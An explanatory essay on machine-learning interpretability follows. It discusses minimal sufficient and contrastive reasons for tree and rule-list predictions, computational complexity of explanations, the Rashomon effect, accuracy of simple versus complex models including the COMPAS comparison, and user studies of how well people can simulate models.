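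A *contrastive reason* explains why the prediction wasn't a different one. It is a set of features that someone could change, keeping the others fixed, to get another prediction. It is minimal if changing only some of those features could never change the prediction. The prediction for the tenant's flat has two minimal contrastive reasons. Reducing the floor area to 50 square metres lowers the prediction to 600 euros, and reducing the building's age to 20 years raises it to 1,050.

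Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If a set of fixed features shared none with some contrastive reason, all the features in that contrastive reason would be free to change, and the prediction could change with them, so the fixed set would not be sufficient. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is sufficient, because the features left free can't change the prediction. Anyone with the complete list of minimal reasons of one kind can therefore work out the complete list of the other. The tenant's contrastive reasons are area alone and age alone, so her sufficient reason must contain both.

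### Redundant conditions in a tree

For example, a tree might test four yes-or-no features, x₁ to x₄, in order, answering yes at the first 1 and no if all four are 0. For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the path to the answer has four conditions: x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1. The first three explain why the tree went on to test x₄, but x₄ = 1 alone guarantees a yes, because a 1 in any other feature would only produce the same answer sooner.

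With 100 features, the same kind of tree has a path of 100 conditions, although one of them is enough to explain the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that the gap between the length of the path and the length of the explanation can grow without limit, even in the smallest possible tree for a function. Testing the features in a different order doesn't help here, because any tree for this function has to test every feature before it can answer no. The last of those tests also leads to a yes, so the path to that yes includes every feature even though only the last one matters.

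Redundant conditions can also mislead. Izza and colleagues use a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post. It predicts "skips" for long posts and "reads" for short posts that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it predicts "reads" only if the author is known. The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions, although "short" and "known author" alone guarantee that prediction. Giving "follow-up" as a reason for "reads" gets its effect backwards, because in this tree being a follow-up can only change the prediction from "reads" to "skips".

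The main example in *No silver bullet* is a tree for tic-tac-toe, from a 2019 paper on optimal sparse trees that Rudin co-wrote. Its five features record whether player X holds the centre and each of the four corners. On one board, X holds the two right-hand corners but not the centre or the left-hand corners. The tree predicts class 1 through a path that tests all five features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev fix the two right-hand corners and try all eight combinations of the other three features. The prediction never changes, so the two corners are a sufficient reason for it. Neither corner is sufficient alone, because removing X from the other changes the prediction to class 0.

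Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think that most people couldn't find this reason by inspecting the tree. They didn't test this, and it may be too pessimistic for a tree of this size. Only three of the tree's eight leaves (the end points that hold its predictions) predict class 0. To confirm the short reason, a reader has to check that each path to those three leaves requires X not to hold one of the two corners. Finding the reason takes more trial and error, and both tasks take longer with a larger tree. The reason applies only to the tree, since holding two corners doesn't decide an actual game.

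A condition can be redundant in this way only if at least two leaves give the same answer. Every leaf of the rent tree predicts a different figure, so violating any condition on a path changes the prediction, and every feature on the path is therefore necessary. A classification tree usually has many leaves but only a few possible answers, which makes redundant conditions much more likely.

A computer can remove the unneeded features quickly. It checks the features on the path one at a time and drops each one if those remaining still rule out every leaf with a different answer. Izza and colleagues give three algorithms for this that run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. They report that the time is negligible in practice.

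### Why rule lists are harder

In a rule list, the conditions of the rule that fires may not be a sufficient reason for the prediction, because changing another feature could make an earlier rule fire instead. A reader of Rudin's Florida list has to consider three rules, which predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

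For a 40-year-old woman with one prior offence, the list predicts no arrest. This prediction comes from the final line, which has no conditions, so the reason has to come from the rules that didn't fire. A reader going through them in order might say that she isn't a man, isn't aged 21 to 23, and doesn't have more than three priors. This is correct, but two of the three features are enough. Her age rules out the first two rules and her single prior offence rules out the third. Alternatively, her sex rules out the first rule and her single prior offence rules out the other two.

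The same prediction therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons, age with priors and sex with priors, and both are equally correct. It also has two minimal contrastive reasons, priors alone and age with sex, because the list would predict arrest if she had five priors or if she were a 19-year-old man. Every sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason, so each sufficient reason here contains priors and either age or sex.

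Rules after the one that fires can matter too. Another example from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev is a rule list that uses seven yes-or-no features. When x₂, x₄ and x₆ are 1 and the others are 0, the third rule fires and predicts 1. The first two rules don't fire because x₁ = 0, and the third fires because x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1. Of these three conditions, x₄ = 1 is unnecessary for the prediction. If x₄ were 0, the third rule wouldn't fire, x₁ = 0 would keep the fourth from firing, and the fifth would fire and also predict 1. A reader who stops at the rule that fired, as people normally do, can't discover that x₄ is unnecessary. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture that for any fixed procedure for explaining rule lists by hand, someone could construct a list on which it produces redundant conditions.

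### Whether a prediction can be changed

A computer can list all the contrastive reasons for a tree's prediction in polynomial time. For each leaf with a different prediction, it collects the set of features used in the conditions that the input violates on the path to that leaf. It then deletes every set that contains a smaller one.

The tree with four features shows why such a list is useful even when the path has no redundant conditions. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the path to "yes" has the single condition x₁ = 1. Only one leaf predicts "no", and its path requires all four features to be 0. The input fails that requirement on x₁ and x₂, so the only minimal contrastive reason is those two features together. A reader who saw only the path might expect changing x₁ to be enough to change the prediction, but the tree would then test x₂ and still predict "yes". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider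 the full procedure too laborious for most people to do by hand, although it should be manageable for a tree with only a few leaves.

For rule lists, deciding whether changing any number of features could change a prediction is provably NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

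The proof starts from a standard NP-complete problem called satisfiability. The problem consists of a set of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. A slightly simplified version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Write one rule for each clause, which predicts 0 if all three alternatives fail. The example becomes "if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, predict 0". Add a final line that predicts 1 for everything else.
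2. Take an input that violates at least one clause, so that the list predicts 0, and ask whether any change to the input would make the prediction 1.
3. The prediction is 1 only if no rule fires, which means that the input satisfies every clause. The prediction can therefore be changed exactly when the original problem has a solution.

Anyone with a fast method for step 2 could use it to solve every satisfiability problem. This difficulty doesn't arise in trees because a path contains all the conditions for reaching its leaf. A rule in a list applies only to inputs that no earlier rule matched, and a reader can't tell from the rule alone whether any such inputs exist.

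This result concerns the worst case among long lists. In the Florida list, a reader can see that five priors would change the prediction. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, had already shown that computing minimal reasons for rule lists is hard in general. But they found that satisfiability solvers computed them very efficiently for the kind of lists used in practice, and could usually list every one.

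### How much redundancy real models have

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured redundancy on public datasets from their earlier work. They used trees from two programs, ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) and IAI (Interpretable AI), and limited the IAI trees to a depth of 6 or 8. Their rule lists came from CN2, a well-known algorithm from 1989.

For each case in a dataset, the experiment started with the explanation a person would get by following a simple procedure. For a tree, this explanation was the set of conditions on the path. For a rule list, it was the conditions of the rule that fired, plus the first violated condition in each earlier rule. A program then removed conditions until it reached a minimal sufficient reason. Redundancy is the share of conditions removed, so the tic-tac-toe explanation, which shrinks from five features to two, has a redundancy of 60%.

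On the worst datasets, average redundancy reached about 60% for the IAI trees and about 50% for the CN2 lists, and was even higher for the ITI trees. In some individual cases, redundancy was between 80% and 100%, where 100% means that the model gives every input the same answer. Many datasets also had cases with no redundancy. A typical tree or list should therefore have less redundancy than the averages for the worst datasets.

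The redundancy figure for rule lists also depends on the procedure used to extract the explanation. In the experiment as described, the procedure takes a condition from every earlier rule, including rules that predict the same class. Those rules couldn't have changed the answer by firing, and the procedure that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest elsewhere in the paper skips them. A careful reader might therefore produce less redundancy than Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured. However, their program doesn't look for the shortest possible reason, and a comparison with the shortest reasons would give the same or higher figures.

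Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 conditions. On one of these paths, which ends in a diagnosis of the disease, at least 10 conditions were redundant. That leaves nine or fewer, just within Rudin's limit for what people can hold in mind. They found the redundant conditions by hand because they couldn't get the tree in a format their software could read. Experts can evidently remove a lot of redundancy from a long path by inspection, though they may not have found all of it here.

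Even a tree that is as small as possible can still contain redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues found them in trees that are provably optimal in size and accuracy, and in trees from textbooks and research papers.

### Which questions are hard for which models

Results like these also allow comparisons between whole families of models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare them by how hard it is for a computer to answer certain questions about a prediction. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper, and an editor who could explain the decision in several ways:

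- The software would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This is the smallest change that alters the answer.
- The paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and the software rejects every such paper. This is a sufficient reason.
- The software accepts only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite the journal. This comes from counting how often inputs with a given property get a particular answer.

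They asked how hard each kind of question is to answer for decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no features. *Decision diagrams* generalise trees by allowing branches to rejoin. A *perceptron* is a linear model that outputs yes if its score reaches a cutoff.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
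| Is a given set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with given values get a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are believed to be harder still. Every question is harder to answer for multilayer networks than for decision diagrams, and every question except counting is harder for them than for perceptrons. This supports the usual view that simple models are easier to explain, though neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are the easier of the two for every question.

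A computer can efficiently find a smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's answer because each feature contributes independently of the others, so the computer can rank features by how strongly they support the answer. Suppose an invented credit rule says yes if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 6, and an applicant has the values (1, 1, 1, 0). The strongest feature, x₁, guarantees only 5 points because the others could be 0. Adding x₂ guarantees 8, so x₁ and x₂ are a smallest sufficient reason. In a tree, a feature's contribution depends on the other features, and no such ranking works in general. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

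Counting is easier for trees because each leaf covers a separate block of inputs, so a computer can add up the sizes of the blocks that get a yes. For a perceptron, the computer has to count the combinations of weights that reach the cutoff. However, Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate this count efficiently, and can find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers.

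The NP-complete entry for trees refers to finding the smallest reason. Removing redundant conditions is fast, but it produces a minimal reason, which isn't always the smallest. Suppose a model predicts yes if x₁ is 1, or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and all three are 1 in the input. Removing x₁ first leaves x₂ and x₃, while removing x₃ and then x₂ leaves only x₁. Both results are minimal, but x₁ alone is the smallest.

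### All inputs, and several models at once

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that the number of minimal reasons for one prediction can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, a checklist might return yes if at least 11 of its 21 boxes are ticked. If someone ticks all 21, any 11 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11. A program can produce one of these reasons instantly, but the others are equally valid.

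Unlike these local reasons, a *global* sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the prediction for every input, so the remaining features never matter. Each model has only one minimal set of this kind. This makes the global problem easier for trees, because an algorithm can find the set in polynomial time, while finding the smallest reason for a single prediction is NP-complete.

For linear models, the reverse is true. The smallest reason for one prediction is easy to find, but finding the smallest global set is coNP-complete. This is because a feature can have a nonzero weight and still never affect the answer. Suppose a model outputs yes when 10a + 10b + c is at least 10, and each feature is 0 or 1. The score is at most 1 when a and b are both 0, and at least 10 otherwise, so c never changes the answer. With hundreds of irregular weights, checking whether a small one ever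 changes the answer requires checking whether some of the others can add up to just below the cutoff. So Räz's point that a reader who knows how a linear model responds at one place knows how it responds everywhere is true of the score, but not of a yes-or-no decision based on it.

Combining simple models makes most of these questions harder. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that checking a sufficient reason or finding the smallest change becomes hard for such ensembles, even if every tree is small. The number of trees matters more than their size. With k trees of at most m leaves each, the researchers' methods take time that grows roughly as mᵏ, the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Three eight-leaf trees have 512 combinations, while 100 such trees have about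 10⁹⁰.

They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones to make computation easier, though a person reading the trees might well prefer many shallow ones. Linear models do worse than trees in combination. Checking a sufficient reason is already hard with only two linear models, because their conditions together can require some of the weights to add up to exactly a given total.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to rule lists and to decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. Some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees, even though decision sets may look simpler. Ordyniak and colleagues also look for conditions that make hard questions manageable, such as a small number of rules or a short explanation. They conclude that a model's interpretability depends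 on the kind of explanation someone wants, because some kinds are harder to compute than others.

All these results describe how a computer's work grows with the size of the model in the worst case. They don't measure how well a person understands a particular six-leaf tree, and Barceló and colleagues say their notion of interpretability isn't the definitive one.

### How much a redundant path matters

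A path with redundant conditions is still a correct reason for the model's answer. It is harder to remember than a minimal one but easier to check. A doctor can compare the 19 conditions of the heart-disease path with a patient's record one at a time and confirm that they lead to the diagnosis. To check a version with nine conditions, she has to make sure that no patient who meets those nine could reach a leaf with a different answer, which means examining the rest of the tree.

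Whether the extra conditions do harm depends on the reader. Someone checking only that the software applied the tree correctly needs the whole path, because it records which tests the software ran. Izza and colleagues are more concerned about doctors, who may overlook the symptoms that matter among others that don't. The tree for posts shows that readers may also think a redundant condition supports the prediction when it counts against it.

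Minimality is also only one standard for judging reasons. It doesn't help a reader choose among the 352,716 reasons in the checklist, or between sex and age in the Florida list. A reader may care which features a reason contains, perhaps because some are easier to understand or to change. The definition also requires a reason to guarantee the prediction for every combination of the other features' values, including impossible ones. If a medical tree tests separately whether a patient is pregnant and whether the patient is female, a minimal reason may include both conditions, although the first implies the second. A guarantee may also be more than the reader needs. Three conditions that nearly always lead to the prediction could be more useful to a doctor than nine that always do. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point to research that addresses these two problems by taking known constraints into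 account or by accepting reasons that are only probably sufficient.

They see good grounds for using trees and rule lists in high-risk settings, partly because software can compute exact reasons for them quickly. In their experiment, each check took a small fraction of a second. But they dispute the belief that people can find short, exact reasons just by looking. A tenant or patient who has only a printout of a large tree can read off a correct reason, but will usually need a program to find a short one.

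## Why training produced this model and not another

The letting agency's formula predicts a rent of 760 euros for the example flat, and its tree predicts 820. A tenant can check both calculations without learning why the agency uses one model and not the other. Which model it uses depends on the old contracts and on the procedure that turned them into a model. Lipton calls an understanding of this procedure algorithmic transparency.

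### Why least squares has one answer

Linear regression usually looks for the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is why statisticians call the method least squares. Suppose the agency has only two contracts, one for 50 square metres at 700 euros and one for 100 square metres at 1,150 euros, and fits the formula rent = w × area. The total error is

(700 − 50w)² + (1,150 − 100w)² = 12,500 + 12,500 × (w − 12)²

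This curve is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at w = 12. The error is twice the minimum at a weight of 11 or 13, and five times the minimum at 10 or 14.

With several features there is still only one lowest point, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two different sets of weights both had the lowest possible error. Averaging them gives a third model, whose predictions lie halfway between those of the first two.
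2. If a flat rents for 700 euros and the two models predict 680 and 720, each has a squared error of 400, while the averaged model has none. In general, the averaged model's squared error is the mean of the other two minus a quarter of the squared gap between their predictions.
3. The averaged model would therefore beat both of the supposedly best ones, unless they agree on every training case.
4. Two different sets of weights can agree on every training case only if some feature is an exact combination of the others, as when every flat has one room per 20 square metres.

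Mathematicians call such bowl-shaped functions convex. A straight line between two points on the graph never runs below it, so a computer that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a second, shallower dip.

Lipton values this guarantee for systems that must retrain automatically on new data. But the guarantee depends on the condition about the features, which always fails when there are more features than training cases, as with 1,000 genes and 100 patients. Many sets of weights then share the lowest error, and the way the software breaks ties determines which set the reader sees.

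### Lasso and logistic regression

Lasso regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The total is still convex, and without redundant features it still has a single minimum. With redundant features, the outcome depends on the units. If two columns hold identical numbers and their best total weight is 10, the splits 10 + 0, 5 + 5 and 3 + 7 give the same predictions and the same penalty, so there is no unique answer. If the redundant columns instead hold floor area and number of rooms, and a weight of 10 on area has the same effect on predictions as a weight of 200 on rooms, lasso puts all the weight on area because the penalty is smaller. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, always has exactly one answer and would give the identical columns 5 each.

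Logistic regression also minimises a convex error, but it has a unique answer only if no weighted sum of the features separates the two classes perfectly. Suppose every borrower with a debt ratio above 0.5 defaulted and nobody below it did. Doubling the constant and the weight moves every predicted probability closer to the correct 0 or 1 and so lowers the error, and doubling them again lowers it further. No weight is best, so the one the software reports depends on when it stopped. Breiman (2001) notes in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that such perfect separation is rare but becomes more likely with more features. Adding products up to the fourth degree turns thirty features into about 40,000.

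### Why tree learning gives no such guarantee

CART chooses a decision tree's questions one at a time, rather than following a convex loss function down to its minimum. It never replaces a question it has already chosen, although pruning may remove it. This kind of search, called greedy, can miss a much better tree.

Suppose the agency wants to predict who will renew a contract. Students renew if the flat is furnished, families renew if it isn't, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree that splits on tenant type and then on furniture is always right. But neither split helps on its own, because half of the students renew and so do half of the families. Now suppose that 60% of the tenants who renew have a balcony, compared with 40% of those who leave, and that balconies are otherwise unrelated to tenant type and furniture. CART splits on the balcony first. After that, neither of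 the other splits helps on its own, so its two-level tree is right only 60% of the time.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that CART doesn't optimise any overall objective. Her earlier paper on high-stakes decisions defines one for trees and rule lists as the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the size of the model. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model by this standard is computationally hard in the worst case, but the CORELS algorithm took less than a minute to find the rule list for the Florida data and prove that no other list scores better. Another model may still score equally well. In the renewal example, a tree that splits on the furniture first has the same size and accuracy.

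Rudin suspects that greedy search is why CART trees predict less well than other models. Recent evidence gives this little support. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that the main benefit of optimised trees was that they had far fewer nodes than greedy trees. The optimised trees predicted slightly less well and took about 100 times as long to train. The researchers limited greedy trees to six levels and each final training run to 300 seconds, so longer searches might do better. Failures as severe as the one in the renewal example seem to be uncommon in ordinary data.

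### Deep networks

Training a deep network also means moving downhill, but on a surface that isn't convex. The network's weights can't be unique, because two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any prediction. The network with two layers of 16 neurons that Merry and colleagues discuss has about 4 × 10²⁶ such arrangements. Averaging a network with its swapped copy usually makes the predictions worse because the two neurons become identical, whereas the average of two best linear models is always as good as either one.

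Swapped copies are harmless because they compute the same function, but training can also produce models that compute different functions. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on data with three features, changing only the random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

Lipton's 2016 statement about the training methods for networks, that "we don't understand how they work", is now too strong. Theorists have since studied *double descent*, in which the error on new data falls again as a model grows beyond the size at which it fits its training data perfectly, and *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits the noise in its training data but still predicts well. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, cite both to show that a model can have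 a very large number of parameters and still predict well. Lipton also complained that nothing guarantees in advance that training will succeed on a new problem, and these results don't provide such a guarantee.

His contrast also doesn't hold for all simple models. CART returns the same tree for the same data, ties aside, but that tree may not be close to the best one.

### Many models with nearly the same error

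Even when a single model has the lowest error, others may be almost as good. With the agency's two contracts, any weight between 11.9 and 12.1 gives an error within 1% of the minimum, and correlated features can make such ranges much wider. The proof of uniqueness also applies only to a fixed list of features, and choosing that list is often part of training.

Breiman considers an analyst who has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression with five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose five. Each choice has one best set of weights, and usually many of the resulting models have errors within 1% of the lowest. He illustrates this with three invented equations that together use 14 variables. Only x₈ appears twice, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst who saw only one of the equations would report its five variables as important without knowing about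 the others. Breiman named this existence of many nearly equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film whose witnesses report the same facts but describe very different events.

Decision trees can be unstable. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Logistic regression becomes unstable in the same way if an analyst cuts 15 variables down to four, because a slight change in the data may well lead to a different four. Averaging many models, each trained on a resampled version of the data, can help. Breiman reports that this improved both accuracy and stability in a study of toxic chemicals. But the average can involve all 15 variables, so the reader no longer has a four-variable model.

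Even the relative sizes of the weights may be accidental. Lin and colleagues review older research in which a rule that gave every variable the same weight sometimes predicted better than one with weights estimated from the data. This can happen when data are scarce and the errors in the estimated weights exceed the true differences in the variables' importance.

A story from Breiman shows how readily people trust a variable they see in a tree. In the late 1970s, he studied why criminal cases in Colorado took so long and presented a large tree to the state's judges. One split separated out District N, where delays were longer. As he left, he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But the tree didn't show that the judges there had caused the delays. Given what Breiman found about removing data, a slightly different set of records might have produced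 a tree that didn't use the district at all.

### The Rashomon set

The appliedAI Institute's *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff?*, a set of seminar slides, gives the formal definition. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class F whose error on the data exceeds the lowest error in the class by no more than a chosen margin θ:

{f in F : error(f) − lowest error ≤ θ}

The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error rate is within θ of the best model's. If the best tree is wrong in 20% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to this set.

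Such a set can be large for trees. Ten yes-or-no features allow 14,442 different classification trees with at most two levels of questions, and about 1.08 billion with at most three. Even with a Rashomon ratio of one in a million, about a thousand of the 1.08 billion would be nearly best. Many of these would be trivial variants, such as trees with the same questions in a different order, but others could use different features. The program TreeFARMS can list every sparse tree in the set for a real dataset, or draw a sample if there are too many.

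This limits the claim that a simple model explains itself. Each tree in the set shows exactly how it computes its predictions, but not that its features are the ones that matter, because another tree may predict as well without them. A person's result can depend on which tree the developer happened to keep. If the agency's formula and its tree fit the old contracts equally well, the 60-euro difference between their predictions for the example flat comes from the choice of model, and neither printout contains a reason for that choice.

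Rudin accepts this and advises against inferring what matters in the world from any single model. Her laboratory's alternative, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, resamples the data many times, collects many good models for each sample and calculates a range of importance values for every variable. These ranges would show when a variable is important in one model but unimportant in most of the others. They describe the data better than one model can, but they take substantial computation and aren't printed on the index card with the model.

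### A large set as good news

Other researchers see the same multiplicity as an advantage. Rudin summarises an argument she made in 2022 with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr. If many complex models predict about equally well, the Rashomon set may be wide enough to contain neighbourhoods of similar functions. A neighbourhood around a wiggly curve includes smoother curves. If the neighbourhood is large enough, one of these smoother curves will be simple enough to read and its error will still be within the margin.

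Noise helps produce the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform about equally well. When outcomes are partly random, complex models learn accidental patterns and do worse on new cases. The developer responds by restricting training to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Rudin concludes that when the Rashomon effect is large, there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

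The argument works only if the simple class can approximate the complex one. In the renewal example, additive models can't, because none of them gets all four combinations of tenant and furniture right. If the agency's data also contained 20 irrelevant features, a great many nearly perfect models would differ only in how they used those features, but none would be additive. A small tree can get all four combinations right, so the right kind of simple model has to be available. The argument also doesn't show how to find that model, which may take a hard search.

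If several simple models are equally accurate, people can choose among them. Doctors might reject a model in which risk falls as a symptom gets worse and pick one that makes medical sense. A company can also pick the model that looks best to a regulator. Chang and colleagues found that two additive models with similar accuracy can differ in whether they show any effect of race.

### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

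Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and supported it with error rates on several datasets:

| Dataset | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
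| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Rudin replies that it depends on whether the outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical records may differ in whether they develop a disease, but a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Much of Breiman's table fits this distinction. The forest made about 4% fewer errors than the single tree on the diabetes data and 73% fewer on the letters data. The glass data fits less well, but its high error may come from having only 214 samples.

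Noise can't be the whole explanation. Rudin counts language among the problems without noise, but the next word in a sentence is often unpredictable, and large networks still predict it far better than simple models do. How much each input means by itself probably matters as much. A blood pressure reading is informative alone, while a pixel or a single word has to be combined with many others.

Rudin also says that Breiman compared forests with the wrong simple models. The risk of reoffending, for example, drops with age and then levels off, which an additive model can show but a linear one can't. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac and Co. (now FICO), told Breiman in a published comment that his models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics. Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought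 this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Simple models let the engineers spot mistakes in the records, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

### The rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin reports that the three-rule list from CORELS, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, has similar rates of true and false positives and negatives to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

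The short list also creates fewer opportunities for clerical mistakes. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

The rule list matched COMPAS, which is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weak evidence about complex models in general. Rudin explains that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the model is secret but not necessarily complicated. Her more relevant evidence is that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well, across several definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

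### Current evidence

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues shows how much the choice of simple model matters. They ran nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The methods ranked clearly on numerical outcomes. Explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was in the next group, and ordinary linear models and single trees were in the lowest. On yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods had no stable order.

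This difference may not arise only because a classifier just has to put each case on the correct side of a cutoff, since the ranking remained unclear when Billa and colleagues scored the predicted probabilities instead. Their results show that requiring a straight-line formula for a numerical outcome often loses accuracy that another readable model would keep. They didn't include forests or deep networks, so their results can't show how far simple models lag behind complex ones.

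A review cited by Lin and colleagues found that machine-learning methods didn't consistently outperform logistic regression in clinical prediction.

### When conditions change

All these comparisons could change when a model is used somewhere else. Lin and colleagues, in a theoretical preprint from October 2026, work out when a linear model would have the advantage. Suppose that in one city, beyond the straight-line trend, rents are 30 euros higher for very new and very old buildings and 30 euros lower for those in between. The agency trains a linear model and a flexible model there, then uses both in a second city, where the same pattern is only *a* times as strong. The flexible model has learned the full 30 euros, so it is wrong by 30 × (1 − *a*). The linear model leaves out the pattern, so it is wrong by 30 × *a*. At *a* = 0.2, the flexible model is wrong by 24 euros and the linear model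 by 6. At *a* = 0.9, the flexible model is wrong by 3 euros and the linear model by 27. The linear model does better whenever *a* is below one half.

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for squared error, assuming that the linear part and the input distribution are the same in both places. If scarce data also give the flexible model larger estimation errors, the linear model can have lower error at somewhat higher values of a. But a linear relationship may also change between cities, and using a linear model does not protect against that. When a curve stays the same between cities, leaving it out only adds error.

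In the 2026 benchmark, the researchers tested the models under changed conditions by removing a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and testing on that quarter. Lasso held up relatively well, while trees and polynomial models dropped in rank. The boosting machines and symbolic regression stayed near the top, so on average their curves were still useful. Lin and colleagues are concerned with a move to another hospital, region or period, so this result doesn't refute them. They recommend holding out whole hospitals or periods for testing, because a random split of the records can't reveal such failures.

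On current evidence, the accuracy gap between simple and complex models is small for tables of meaningful features with noisy outcomes, such as reoffending, credit default, equipment failure and many clinical predictions. Even then, the simple model may need curves or a few interactions. The gap is large for raw images and text, and it can be noticeable for raw measurements over time, as in the intensive-care study by Lipton and colleagues. Billa and colleagues couldn't predict from a dataset's properties which classifier would do best on it, so developers have to try several. Rudin has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

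## What people can do with a simple model

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through it in reasonable time. Researchers can check this by giving people a model and asking them what it will predict. The letting agency may also want its staff to say how a rent changes when one input changes, notice when the formula is wrong, and use it to set better rents. Someone who does well at one of these tasks may still do badly at the others.

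Experiments on what people can do with a simple model are fairly rare. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested three model formats on inexperienced users and noted that most research aimed at accuracy rather than comprehensibility. The larger experiments below date from 2018 to 2022.

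### Predicting the output

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, participants worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then its answer after a small change to one feature. The data were invented and the features had letters for names, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. The researchers chose the cases so that guessing would be right half the time. They analysed responses from the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort.

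| Model | Right about the output | Right after a change | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people do significantly better than guessing at both tasks. Trees and logistic regression meet this standard and the network doesn't, but the standard is low. If everyone who could follow a model answered correctly and everyone else guessed, then only about 54% of participants could follow the tree, and about 27% the logistic regression.

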